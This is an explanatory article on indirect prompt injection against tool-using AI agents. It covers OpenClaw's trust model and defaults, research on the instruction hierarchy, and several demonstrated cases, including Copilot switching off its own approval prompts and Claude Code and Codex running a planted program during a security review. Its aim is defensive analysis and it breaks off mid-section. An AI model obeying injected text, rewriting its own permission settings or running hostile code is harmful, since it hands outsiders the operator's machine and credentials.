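# Indirect prompt injection and the trusted-operator assumption: who commands an AI agent, and how strongly to isolate it

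## What does "only my own agent issues commands" assume?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. People use agents to write and test code, sort email and look things up on the web.

An agent can run programs, so whoever sets one up has to decide how strongly to isolate it from the rest of the machine. Many people isolate it only lightly, reasoning that nothing hostile will run because only they give the agent commands. The main challenge to that reasoning is indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material the agent reads during a legitimate task, such as a web page, an email or a file in a code repository. If the model acts on those instructions, the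 outsider has commanded the agent without logging in.

### The agent loop

In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the company behind the Claude models walks through a small job. A person types one request, to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts, and the following happens:

1. The model requests a run of the tests. The software runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures.
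2. The model requests two files, the source code and its tests. The software returns their contents.
3. The model requests an edit, then another run of the tests. All three now pass.
4. The model replies in plain text that it has fixed the bug. The reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

The person wrote one sentence here. Everything else that shaped the model's choices was tool output, the content a tool returns to the model. On a bigger job the loop can chain dozens of tool calls, and Anthropic's kit doesn't limit them unless the developer sets a limit. The kit also reports tool results under the same message type as anything the person types during the task. The loop gives text the model was only supposed to read a chance to influence what it does, though why a model might follow such text is a question about how models work.

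The harness is the software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs tool calls and enforces permissions. The model cannot open a file or start a program itself, so it sends a request, which the harness may run, refuse, or hold until a person confirms it (an approval prompt). If the harness refuses, the model receives the refusal as its tool result and usually tries something else. A limit enforced by the harness applies whatever the model has read, while a limit that exists only as an instruction works only if the model follows it.

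The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent. The agent acts on the operator's authority, often using the operator's own files and logged-in accounts. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach.

### Two kinds of deployment

In a trusted-operator deployment, the owner bases security on the assumption that every command comes from the operator. That leaves only accidents to plan for, such as the model misunderstanding a request or deleting the wrong folder. In an untrusted-input deployment, the owner assumes that an outsider may have chosen some of the commands, and so has to plan for an attacker who will look for gaps.

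The trusted-operator assumption can become less accurate without any change to the software. If the agent that fixed the tests works on code that only its operator writes, the assumption may be quite accurate. If the operator then asks it to look into a bug report from a stranger, the agent reads text that the stranger chose, while its safeguards are still the ones that suited the earlier job.

### OpenClaw, where the assumption is explicit

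OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people host on their own machines and talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services. It can run shell commands, read and write files, fetch web pages, schedule tasks and send messages in its owner's name. Its central process, the gateway, checks who is calling, routes messages and applies the rules on tools. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes much the same cycle as Anthropic's example: a message comes in, the harness assembles the model's context, the model runs, tools execute and a reply goes out.

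OpenClaw is a useful case because its maintainers have written down whom they trust, in *Security trust model*. They support one trust boundary per gateway, which means a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. They do not support a gateway shared by people who might attack each other. Such people need separate gateways, and ideally separate machines or at least separate operating-system accounts.

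The maintainers' reason is that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's power to use them. If the agent can read the operator's files, then so, in effect, can each person whose messages it accepts. The identifiers that separate conversations don't limit this access, because they only route messages and don't control permissions. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can also list and read the sessions of every other agent on the gateway. Anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration counts as a trusted operator. The maintainers sensibly decline to promise that one user of a gateway will be protected from another, because they could not keep that promise under this design.

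The default for running commands follows from the same assumption. On the gateway's own machine, OpenClaw runs commands without restricting them to a list of permitted programs or asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists these settings as security "full" and ask "off", a combination nicknamed YOLO mode. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* says that tools also run directly on the host machine unless the operator turns the sandbox on. Sandboxed tools run by default in a container with no network access, but the gateway process stays on the host.

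The maintainers call the no-approval default "intentional UX" (user experience) and say that it is not a vulnerability by itself. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's security guidance describes it as the chosen default for trusted personal assistants, to be tightened only when the operator's own threat model calls for it. The default reflects a concern for usefulness, since an assistant that asks before every command is much less helpful. The project's stated aims include "strong defaults without killing capability", with the risky paths explicit and under the operator's control. And if the only person giving orders is also the one answering the approval prompts, those prompts mostly guard against the model's own mistakes.

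OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five settings, from blocking host commands entirely to running them all. For coding agents, the maintainers suggest a middle setting that is more cautious than the default. It runs familiar commands at once and has an automatic reviewer look at many of the rest.

OpenClaw's trust site states that host commands are denied by default unless they are on an approved list, and that the user is prompted about any that are not. The technical documentation contradicts this in several places, in far more detail, and is probably the better guide to what the software does. An operator who had read only the trust site would wrongly believe that this safeguard was on by default.

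### Why OpenClaw closes most injection reports

Security researchers who find that they can inject instructions into OpenClaw, and report it, will usually see the report closed with no action. The maintainers list "prompt-injection-only chains" among the findings they do not treat as vulnerabilities, unless the chain also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. (The trust site, again at odds with the rest, declares that nothing is out of scope.)

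An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* contains the fullest explanation. It tells readers to assume that injected content can manipulate the model, and it places the security boundaries outside the model, in authentication, tool policy, sandboxing, command approvals, and control of the host and its configuration. An injection counts as a vulnerability when it crosses one of these boundaries. If it only changes what the model tries to do, the maintainers have no broken control to repair, because they already assumed this could happen. The policy also excludes reports whose only finding is that a command ran on the host while the sandbox was off, since that is documented behaviour.

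Requiring reports to show a specific broken boundary also lets the maintainers sort through them. They complain of a large volume of AI-generated scanner findings, and the project had no budget for paying researchers.

Two reports did meet the test, and both concern a tool that lets the agent change the gateway's own settings. OpenClaw guarded this tool with a list of operator settings that the model was forbidden to change. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026) records that the list omitted some of these settings, including the sandbox policy and the gateway's login settings. A prompt-injected model with access to the tool could have made lasting changes to them. The maintainers rated the flaw medium severity and extended the list in version 2026.4.20.

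OpenClaw's settings soon outgrew the hand-kept list, which left the model able to change some that affect command execution, network behaviour and credential forwarding. The changes could survive a restart. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes the flaw in advisory GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, dated 5 May 2026 and rated high. The maintainers reversed the guard's approach, and since version 2026.4.23 it has allowed changes to only a few named settings.

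The maintainers kept the flaw's high rating even though only the owner could reach the tool. Their reason was that the agent "is not a trusted principal" (a principal is a party to whom a system grants permissions). Anyone who can edit the configuration counts as an operator, so a model that could rewrite those settings would gain some of the operator's powers, and so would whoever had injected instructions into it.

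### Are the two positions consistent?

The maintainers' positions can look inconsistent. They close reports of prompt injection, but they also tell operators to "assume the model can be manipulated" and issue a high-severity advisory because an injected model could change some settings.

It is consistent as a rule for sorting bug reports, because both positions follow from the premise that the model is not a security boundary. On that premise, fooling the model breaks no security promise, but a fooled model that gets past a guard has broken the guard. Similarly, a bank that expects con artists to deceive a clerk now and then might not investigate every successful lie, but it would want to know at once if a deceived clerk could open the vault.

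OpenClaw's maintainers recommend deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then considering the model. The design should limit the blast radius of manipulation, which is everything that can be read, changed or sent if the agent follows an outsider's instruction. But a default installation lacks two of the main controls that would limit it, because the sandbox is off and host commands need no approval. If OpenClaw runs under its owner's everyday account, the blast radius includes roughly whatever the owner can reach. An injection that ends in a command on the host may then cross no boundary, in which case the policy doesn't count it as a vulnerability.

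The maintainers could fairly reply that the controls exist, are documented, and can be turned on. But operators who haven't thought about the matter get the defaults, and they are the people most likely to be relying on the trusted-operator assumption without knowing it. Behaviour classed as "not a vulnerability" can still be dangerous. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, documented a case in which untrusted content led OpenClaw to use tools without approval.

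### Logging in and having influence

"Only my own agent issues commands" combines two claims, that only the operator can log in to the agent and give it tasks, and that only the operator can influence what the agent does. Authentication secures only the first, because it verifies who sent a request but not who wrote the text the model reads while carrying it out.

Suppose an operator logs in with a valid token and asks the agent to summarise a web page. The request passes every identity check, but a stranger wrote the page, and its text still enters the model's context.

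OpenClaw's *Security and access control* explains that on most channels, a stranger who messages the assistant receives a pairing code, and OpenClaw doesn't process the message until the operator approves the sender. The same page warns that outside content can still carry instructions to the model "even if you are the only sender".

OpenClaw also has separate settings for who can trigger the agent and for what additional text the model sees, such as quoted replies and thread history. By default, OpenClaw doesn't filter this additional text. If an approved member of a group chat replies to a message from someone who is not approved, the quoted message can reach the model along with the reply.

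Putting the main controls side by side, with the defaults from OpenClaw's documentation, shows which of the two claims the standard installation protects:

| Control | What it decides | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway login | Who can call the gateway | Required |
| Pairing for direct messages | Whose messages reach the model | On for most channels |
| Context visibility | Whether quoted text from unapproved people reaches the model | Lets it through |
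| Approval of host commands | Whether a proposed command needs a check before it runs | Off |
| Sandbox | What a running command can reach | Off |

OpenClaw's login controls are on, but most of the controls that would contain an agent under someone else's influence are off. OpenClaw does label outside text as untrusted before the model sees it, unless the operator disables this. But the label helps only if the model follows it, and the maintainers describe guardrails in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) as soft guidance.

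Running separate gateways is sound advice, but it addresses only one of the two worries. If three flatmates who do not trust each other each run their own gateway, none of them can command another's assistant, but all three assistants will still read web pages that may contain injected instructions.

Influencing an agent is less reliable than logging in to it, which favours the operator. Someone with a working password can simply give orders, while the author of a web page can only try to sway the model, which may well ignore the attempt. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* therefore treats a robust model as the first layer of defence and the easiest to adopt, and tells operators to keep enforced limits for anything they must not lose. Whether a page's author can influence the agent is thus a matter of probability, which has to be measured.

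The claim is true in some deployments. One is a chat-only assistant that has no tools and gets all its text from its owner, and the maintainers are relaxed about running even small models there. An agent with a command line could also qualify if it reads nothing that an outsider can write. That condition is hard to keep, since even the output of a routine test run may include an error message from a library that somebody else wrote. For any agent that reads untrusted input, the maintainers' earlier guidance was to turn on the sandbox and keep a strict list of permitted tools.

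## Who can give the agent orders once it reads outside text?

An error message written by a stranger can change what an agent does because the model receives it as text, just like the operator's request. The harness combines both into a single input.

### How text becomes a command

Suppose an operator asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains a sentence addressed to AI agents. The sentence can lead to an action as follows:

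1. The harness starts the model's input with the system instructions and adds the operator's request.
2. The model requests the page. The harness fetches it and adds its text to the same input.
3. Software converts the whole input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and places them in one sequence. Special markers show where each part begins and whether it came from the system, the user or a tool.
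4. The model predicts the next token from everything before it, then the one after that. Any part of the sequence can affect the prediction, including the page.
5. If the new tokens make up a tool call, the harness runs it with the operator's permissions, subject to whatever checks the operator has turned on.

The harness receives the same kind of tool call in step 5 whether the page or the operator's request prompted it.

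Developers train models to use the markers from step 3. The model should give the most weight to system instructions, then to the user's request, and should treat tool output as information rather than commands. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. But the model has only learned the ranking from examples, and nothing in its architecture enforces it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers process text from every source, with no hard barrier between instructions and data.

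Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers affect a model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the marker. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In all four models tested, the classifier still put the probability of user text at 76–88% and the probability of tool output at no more than 20%, which suggests that the label did not decide how the models represented the text.

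So these models seem to identify the source of text more by how it sounds than by how the harness has labelled it. This puts operators at risk, because whoever writes a web page controls how it sounds. Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 injection attempts against an agent, and the success rate rose from 2% among the attempts that registered least strongly as user text to 70% among those that registered most strongly. Their classifier work covered models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at distinguishing between sources.

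### The confused deputy

Programs were misusing their authority on someone else's behalf long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

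The compiler had permission to write to the billing file only to do its job for Tymshare. Hardy argued that it held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write. Checking file names would not have solved this, because users sometimes had good reasons to write to other directories, the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and somebody would have had to update the compiler for each new sensitive file.

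Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

AI agents fit the description fairly well. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) write in *Authority Is Not a String* that the harness has the user's privileges while the model chooses what to use them on. But Tymshare's compiler served two parties who were both entitled to use it, whereas someone who writes a web page has no right to direct the agent. The damage can also be broader, because an outsider who influences an agent may be able to change its whole task, while the Tymshare user could only redirect one output file.

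### When the user is not the one prompting

Developers knew about prompt injection before they connected models to many tools. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022, according to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026). At first, researchers mostly pictured a user typing hostile instructions into a model's input box. Such a user attacks a system they can already access, which is a manageable problem when the operator is the only user.

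In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user supplies the instructions. They demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own.

"Not what you've signed up for" mainly argues that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing an untrusted document resembles running an untrusted program. When the paper appeared in early 2023, this was partly an analogy, since many applications that used retrieval did little beyond searching and chatting. It is closer to literally true of an agent with a command line, because a document can cause that agent to run a program.

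### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Web developers solved a similar-looking problem years ago. Many websites use databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written site might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL there and can get the database to run it.

The remedy is the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database fills the blank with that text as a value and never runs it as a command, whatever the visitor types.

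David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. A database handles commands and values differently, so programmers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, so any markers a developer puts around a document, and any instruction to treat it as data, are just more tokens in the sequence.

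That forecast applies to models as developers build them now. *ASIDE* (2025) and *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) propose architectures that represent text differently depending on its role or source. Such designs might eventually provide a firmer boundary.

Even with a perfect record of where each sentence came from, an agent would still have to let outside text influence its actions. A surname in a search box never needs to influence which command a database runs, but a bug report is useless to a coding agent unless it influences what the agent does next. If the developer blocks that influence completely, the agent can't do its job.

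*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send a completed report to a given address. If the user wants a summary, the line is part of the content, and an agent that sent the report would have followed an injection. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same line is a legitimate command. A filter that examines only the line cannot tell these cases apart. Knowing that the source is trustworthy isn't enough either, because a user can trust a colleague's emails without authorising every instruction in them.

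David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, as Hardy's capabilities would have fixed the compiler, but they should expect a language model to remain somewhat confusable and limit the damage it can do, much as OpenClaw's maintainers advise.

David C passes on a rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the powers its owner would give that stranger. The rule is appealingly simple, but a coding agent that followed it would no longer be allowed to fix a bug after opening a stranger's report of it.

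### Influence without authority

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, give a compact formal picture of indirect prompt injection. Write G for the user's task, X for the external content that the agent consults, and M for the part of X that an attacker controls. In slightly simplified notation, the sequence is:

G → agent → X, which contains M → altered behaviour

The user's task leads the agent to consult an outside source that contains an attacker's text, and that text changes what the agent does next. The user's task brings the agent to the text, so the attacker doesn't have to contact the agent or even be online at the time.

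The security failure is that M affects the agent's plans or actions as though M's author had authority to give it instructions. Wang and colleagues call this an authority mismatch. A web page's owner has the right to decide what the page says, and a tool's provider has the right to decide what data the tool returns, but this doesn't give either of them the right to decide what somebody else's agent does.

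An operator who gives an agent access to an email inbox also gives everyone who knows the address a way to put text in front of the model, and can easily do so without noticing. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend tracking separately who has delegated authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. The inbox belongs in both records because the operator authorises the agent to use it and strangers fill it with text.

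The mismatch affects more than one kind of tool. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", which appears to be much the same mismatch. Chu classified the papers alone, so other reviewers might have sorted some differently.

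An agent under outside influence may not do anything visibly wrong. In the main experiments by Wang and colleagues, a provider could write only the text attached to its own product, and could not see the user's private information or change the agent's permissions. Its text could still lead the agent to tailor a case for the product to the user, using details the agent was allowed to read. In the most affected of three test environments, simulated users chose the product about 87% of the time, compared with about 10% when the text was neutral. An operator who watched only for forbidden actions would have missed this influence, because the agent didn't need to take any.

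### Counting the possible authors

A developer who maintains a public JavaScript project might ask an agent to fix a reported bug. In a case like this, Bouras and colleagues treat the developer's request, the system prompt the developer configured and the developer's private settings as trusted. They treat everything from the repository or from command output as untrusted, including the project's documentation and any instruction files the agent loads automatically.

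The people who can write something in the untrusted part include:

| Possible author | What the agent might read | Who can become one |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Source code, comments, tests, documentation | Anyone whose change a maintainer accepts, or anyone who proposes a change if the agent reads proposals |
| Issue reporters | The bug report and the replies to it | Usually anyone with an account on the hosting site |
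| Dependency authors | Library code, library documentation, error messages | Maintainers of the project's libraries, and of the libraries those use |
| Web page owners | Reference pages, forum answers, search results | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one |
| Users of the software | Logs that record what they typed | Anyone who can use the running software |

An attacker needs little skill or access to join this list. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) ranks attackers by capability. Those at the lowest level have no access to private repositories, but they can post issues, proposed changes, code comments and web pages, which is enough to put text in front of this agent.

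The developer could, with some effort, list the dependency authors by name. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025) found that projects on npm, the main JavaScript package registry, declare an average of 30.9 direct dependencies, compared with 4.2 on Python's registry, PyPI. Those libraries also use other libraries. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) found that the average npm package relied, directly or indirectly, on code from 40 maintainers, and that more than 600 highly popular packages each relied on at least 100 maintainers. The 2019 figures are old, and the average number of maintainers was rising at the time. However, an agent fixing one bug will read text from only a few of these people.

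Injection also gives dependency authors the least new power, because the developer already runs their code and a malicious one could attack the machine without an agent. It gives issue reporters much more. Before the developer used an agent, they could only ask a person to do something. Now the text of their bug reports goes into the input of a program that can run commands. Someone who types strange text into the software's search box can also reach the agent, perhaps without knowing it exists, if the software logs the search and the agent later reads the log.

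Bouras and colleagues describe an attack on such an agent that could look ordinary. A test file, planted by a contributor or through a compromised dependency, prints what appears to be an official build message with a request to change the source code. Because the developer asked the agent to run the tests and edit the source, neither reading the message nor making the change would seem out of place.

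With ten contributors and forty dependency maintainers, the developer could name about fifty people. But the issue tracker, the web and the running software are open to more or less anyone, so the full count has no useful upper limit. Making the project private would reduce the contributors and issue reporters to colleagues, but leave the other three rows much as they were. At least as many people as the table suggests may influence the agent's commands, and probably more, because a contributor might paste in an answer from a forum, or a thief might take over a maintainer's account.

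### Reading is not obeying

The developer might reply that the agent can read text from everyone on this list without obeying them. A well-trained model should notice when a bug report contains orders and continue its work without following them.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* also distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. The distinction is correct, since many injections fail. When Ye and colleagues hid a standard injection in a web page, all but one of the models they tested followed it at most 2% of the time.

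Training can improve robustness further. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions from different sources, while software generated new adversarial examples. The model's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss of capability. It also reached the ceiling of an internal test of prompt injection against agents.

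This is a substantial gain, but 94.1% still leaves some failures, and the internal test was static, so it did not adapt its attempts to the model. Averages can also hide weak spots. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found in *IH-Benchmark* that several models resisted unauthorised tool actions more reliably than they resisted injected instructions about the language or factual content of a reply.

Ye and colleagues argue that current models often refuse injected instructions because they recognise a familiar kind of attack, without correctly identifying where the text came from. If so, a good score on familiar attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist unfamiliar ones. In their tests, a less familiar kind of injection succeeded 56–70% of the time against the same models, which supports this view.

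The developer could make the more modest claim that no security control is perfect and that a small enough chance of the agent obeying instructions in outside text is acceptable. That is reasonable, and it may well be right for some deployments, depending on how much the agent reads and what it can damage. But it replaces the claim that only the operator can issue commands with an estimate that other people's attempts will probably fail, and the developer has to revisit that estimate whenever the model or the attacks change.

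Training changes how likely an agent is to obey a given piece of text, but not who can write it. Even if next year's model is half as likely to follow an instruction hidden in a bug report, the person who filed the report could still give the agent commands, and so could everyone else in the table. To remove issue reporters from the table, the developer would have to stop the agent from reading what they write.

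## When has text in a repository led to code running on a developer's machine?

Security researchers have shown several times since 2025 that an outsider can get code running on a developer's machine by writing text that an AI agent reads. The sequence from that text to code running with the agent's privileges is an injection-to-execution chain. To judge one, it helps to know who could write the text, which task led the agent to read it, what ran, whose privileges it used, which control was missing and how the vendor responded.

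Researchers set up four of the five cases below as demonstrations. In the fifth, the maintainer of a real library published an instruction aimed at other people's agents.

### A coding agent that could change its own permissions

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside editors such as Visual Studio Code. In agent mode it can edit files and run commands, and it normally asks the developer before running a command. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how an injection could remove the need for approval. Copilot could edit project files without asking, including the settings that determined whether its commands needed approval.

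In the demonstration, the outsider's text was in a source code file that the developer was working on with Copilot's chat. Copilot turned off its approval prompts and then opened the computer's calculator, a standard, harmless way to show that an attacker can run programs. In a further demonstration, it downloaded malware and connected the machine to a remote server. Everything ran with the developer's privileges. The text could also have come from a web page, a bug report or a tool's response, so nearly anyone whose writing Copilot read could have written it.

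The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, said some weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix in August. A second researcher had reported the same flaw and a third seems to have found it in parallel, so it can't have been very hard to find. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the entry for CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates its severity 7.8 out of 10 and lists Visual Studio 2022 releases from 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12 as affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw the day after publication.

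The first fix may have been incomplete. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces a November 2025 post by a researcher who reported bypassing the fix and said Microsoft had issued a second one, under the number CVE-2025-64660. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) lists the second flaw with a severity of 8 and no known exploitation. Microsoft classed the first flaw as command injection and the second as improper access control. Improper access control arguably describes the first flaw better too, because Copilot had access to settings that only the developer should have controlled.

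OpenClaw's maintainers issued their two advisories for much the same mistake, which let a model rewrite the rules meant to restrain it. By their test, the Copilot flaw would also have counted as a vulnerability because the injection got past an approval check.

Approval prompts at least gave Microsoft something specific to fix. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested attacks on Copilot with several models and found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant, though he could still trick it reliably. The Stack quotes him as concluding that better models may eventually allow fewer confirmations, but that for now people need to monitor what the model does.

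### OpenHands and a web page

OpenHands is a coding agent from All Hands AI. In Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, the researcher asked it only to load a website. OpenHands followed instructions on the page to download and run a program, which gave the researcher remote control of the system.

The text was on a web page, so this is not strictly a repository case. The researcher names GitHub bug reports as another likely route, without demonstrating it, and notes that coding agents often look things up on the web in the middle of a job. The request was also artificially simple, since the agent only had to open one page. An agent fixing a real bug might be less likely to follow the page's instructions. But the researcher had written the page for an earlier attack on a different agent, Anthropic's computer-use demonstration, and changed only the program to download. Because the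 attack worked on a second product without being adapted to it, it probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the first.

The program ran with whatever access OpenHands had. All Hands AI already advised people who ran the agent locally to use a sandbox, which would have confined the damage to the code, data and secrets inside it. OpenHands did not pause before running commands or moving between websites, and the researcher recommended that it should. He also suggested limiting the agent's network connections.

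All Hands AI received the report on 13 March 2025 and acknowledged it on 30 March, after two follow-up messages. It did not answer further messages in June and July, and the researcher published in August. An operator who relied on the vendor to announce the problem would have heard nothing for about five months.

### A repository with no malicious code in it

Checking a repository before letting an agent into it can miss these attacks. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a case, built by two researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, in which that check would have found nothing. The researchers asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent followed the project's setup instructions, and one of the steps opened a live command line on the machine for the attacker.

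The repository held no malicious code. The harmful command came from elsewhere during setup, so neither a human reviewer nor a scanner could have found it in the files, and the model never saw it. The attacker needed only to publish a repository and get a developer interested in trying it.

The command line ran under the developer's own account, so the attacker could have read every password and access key in the agent's environment and installed something to keep access after the session ended. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) also lists source code and browser sessions as at risk.

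Hall and Engelbrecht identify visibility as the missing control and want agents to show what a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. eWeek recommends stricter limits, including sandboxes, accounts with fewer privileges, and egress control, which restricts where an environment can send data over the network. Egress control seems more dependable here, since it could have blocked the connection back to the attacker whether or not anyone understood the setup step. Neither account includes a response from Anthropic.

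Hall and Engelbrecht do not report which model they used, its permission settings or the number of attempts. The demonstration therefore shows that the chain can work, but not how often.

A developer who followed the same instructions by hand would have suffered the same attack, and people ran setup scripts from strangers long before they had agents. But using an agent reduces the attention the step gets. Developers who type the command themselves have at least one chance to question it. If they hand the job to an agent, they see a short message that the environment is ready and may assume that the agent checked. The case is still evidence against the trusted-operator assumption, but it is weaker evidence that agents create a new danger.

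### Friendly Fire

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published a demonstration in July 2026 that does not face the same objection. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added their own material to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. They asked an agent, in one ordinary sentence, to test the library's security, and the agent ran the researchers' hostile program as part of the review.

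That program could run when someone asked an agent to check whether the library was safe. Just using the library would not have started it, because nothing in the library's own code ran it.

Milanov and Khlaaf call the attack Friendly Fire. It worked against two products:

| Agent | Versions tested | Models | Permission mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Auto mode |
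| Codex (OpenAI) | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

In both modes an automatic reviewer lets through the commands it considers safe and holds back the rest. Otherwise the researchers used standard installations, with no plugins or custom configuration. According to the AI Now Institute, the attack also avoids the warning Claude Code shows before it trusts a folder, because it does not depend on the configuration files that earlier attacks used.

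A maintainer who turns hostile could have written such text, or an intruder who takes over a maintainer's project or its published packages. Both have happened to other libraries. An organisation that has an agent check every update automatically might trigger the attack with nobody watching.

The researchers developed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library but ran the program anyway. Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed a different inconsistency and also ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither found them. Asking the agent to check for hostile text before it starts work is therefore a weak safeguard, at least with these two models.

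The program ran with the agent's access to the machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the tested setup had no sandbox, so the automatic reviewer was the only control between the model's decision and the host.

The demonstration stopped as soon as the program ran. The researchers did not try to escape from a sandbox, gain further privileges or move to other machines, though they argue that an attacker might, and cite published flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. They write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate, so an operator can't tell whether it succeeds nearly always or only fairly often. The Hacker News found no reports of anyone using the technique in a real attack.

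The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about the work, although it fell outside both companies' security disclosure policies. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that neither company had answered a request for comment before publication.

### Could a better model have prevented it?

Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that vendors cannot fix the flaw by improving the model. They advise against letting any agent read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach a sensitive system. They don't think closer supervision would make this safe, because people who approve many requests stop paying attention, and developers without security training might not recognise the attack.

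One attack worked on models from two companies, which is good evidence that the models share a weakness. It is weaker evidence that no future model could resist, since the researchers tested only four models on one modified library. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that training won't remove the weakness but disagrees that this rules out using agents for defence. He blames the combination of untrusted data, command execution and sensitive access in a single process, with only a classifier as a guard. His narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because Friendly Fire did not test an agent whose operator had kept those three things separate.

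Anthropic now relies more on auto mode. In July 2026, users still had to choose it. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. He also quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic saying at a July event that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

Nobody appears to have published a retest of Friendly Fire on newer models. However, Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind Embrace The Red, reported that a different attack on Claude Code in auto mode with the newer Claude Opus 5 succeeded about 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. This makes it hard to believe that Anthropic had mitigated every attack by August, though it doesn't show whether Friendly Fire would work on Opus 5.

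Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to Crosley's summary in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company regards auto mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and operating-system isolation and egress control as the real boundary. OpenClaw's maintainers reason the same way about injection reports, with the same drawback for users who accept the defaults.

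### An instruction that Claude Code refused

Injected text sometimes fails, as it did in one well-documented attempt outside a laboratory. On 25 May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a library for testing Java programs, released version 1.10.0 with an instruction telling AI agents to delete the tests and code associated with jqwik. The maintainer wrote the instruction deliberately, and Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) stresses that nobody had broken in or stolen credentials.

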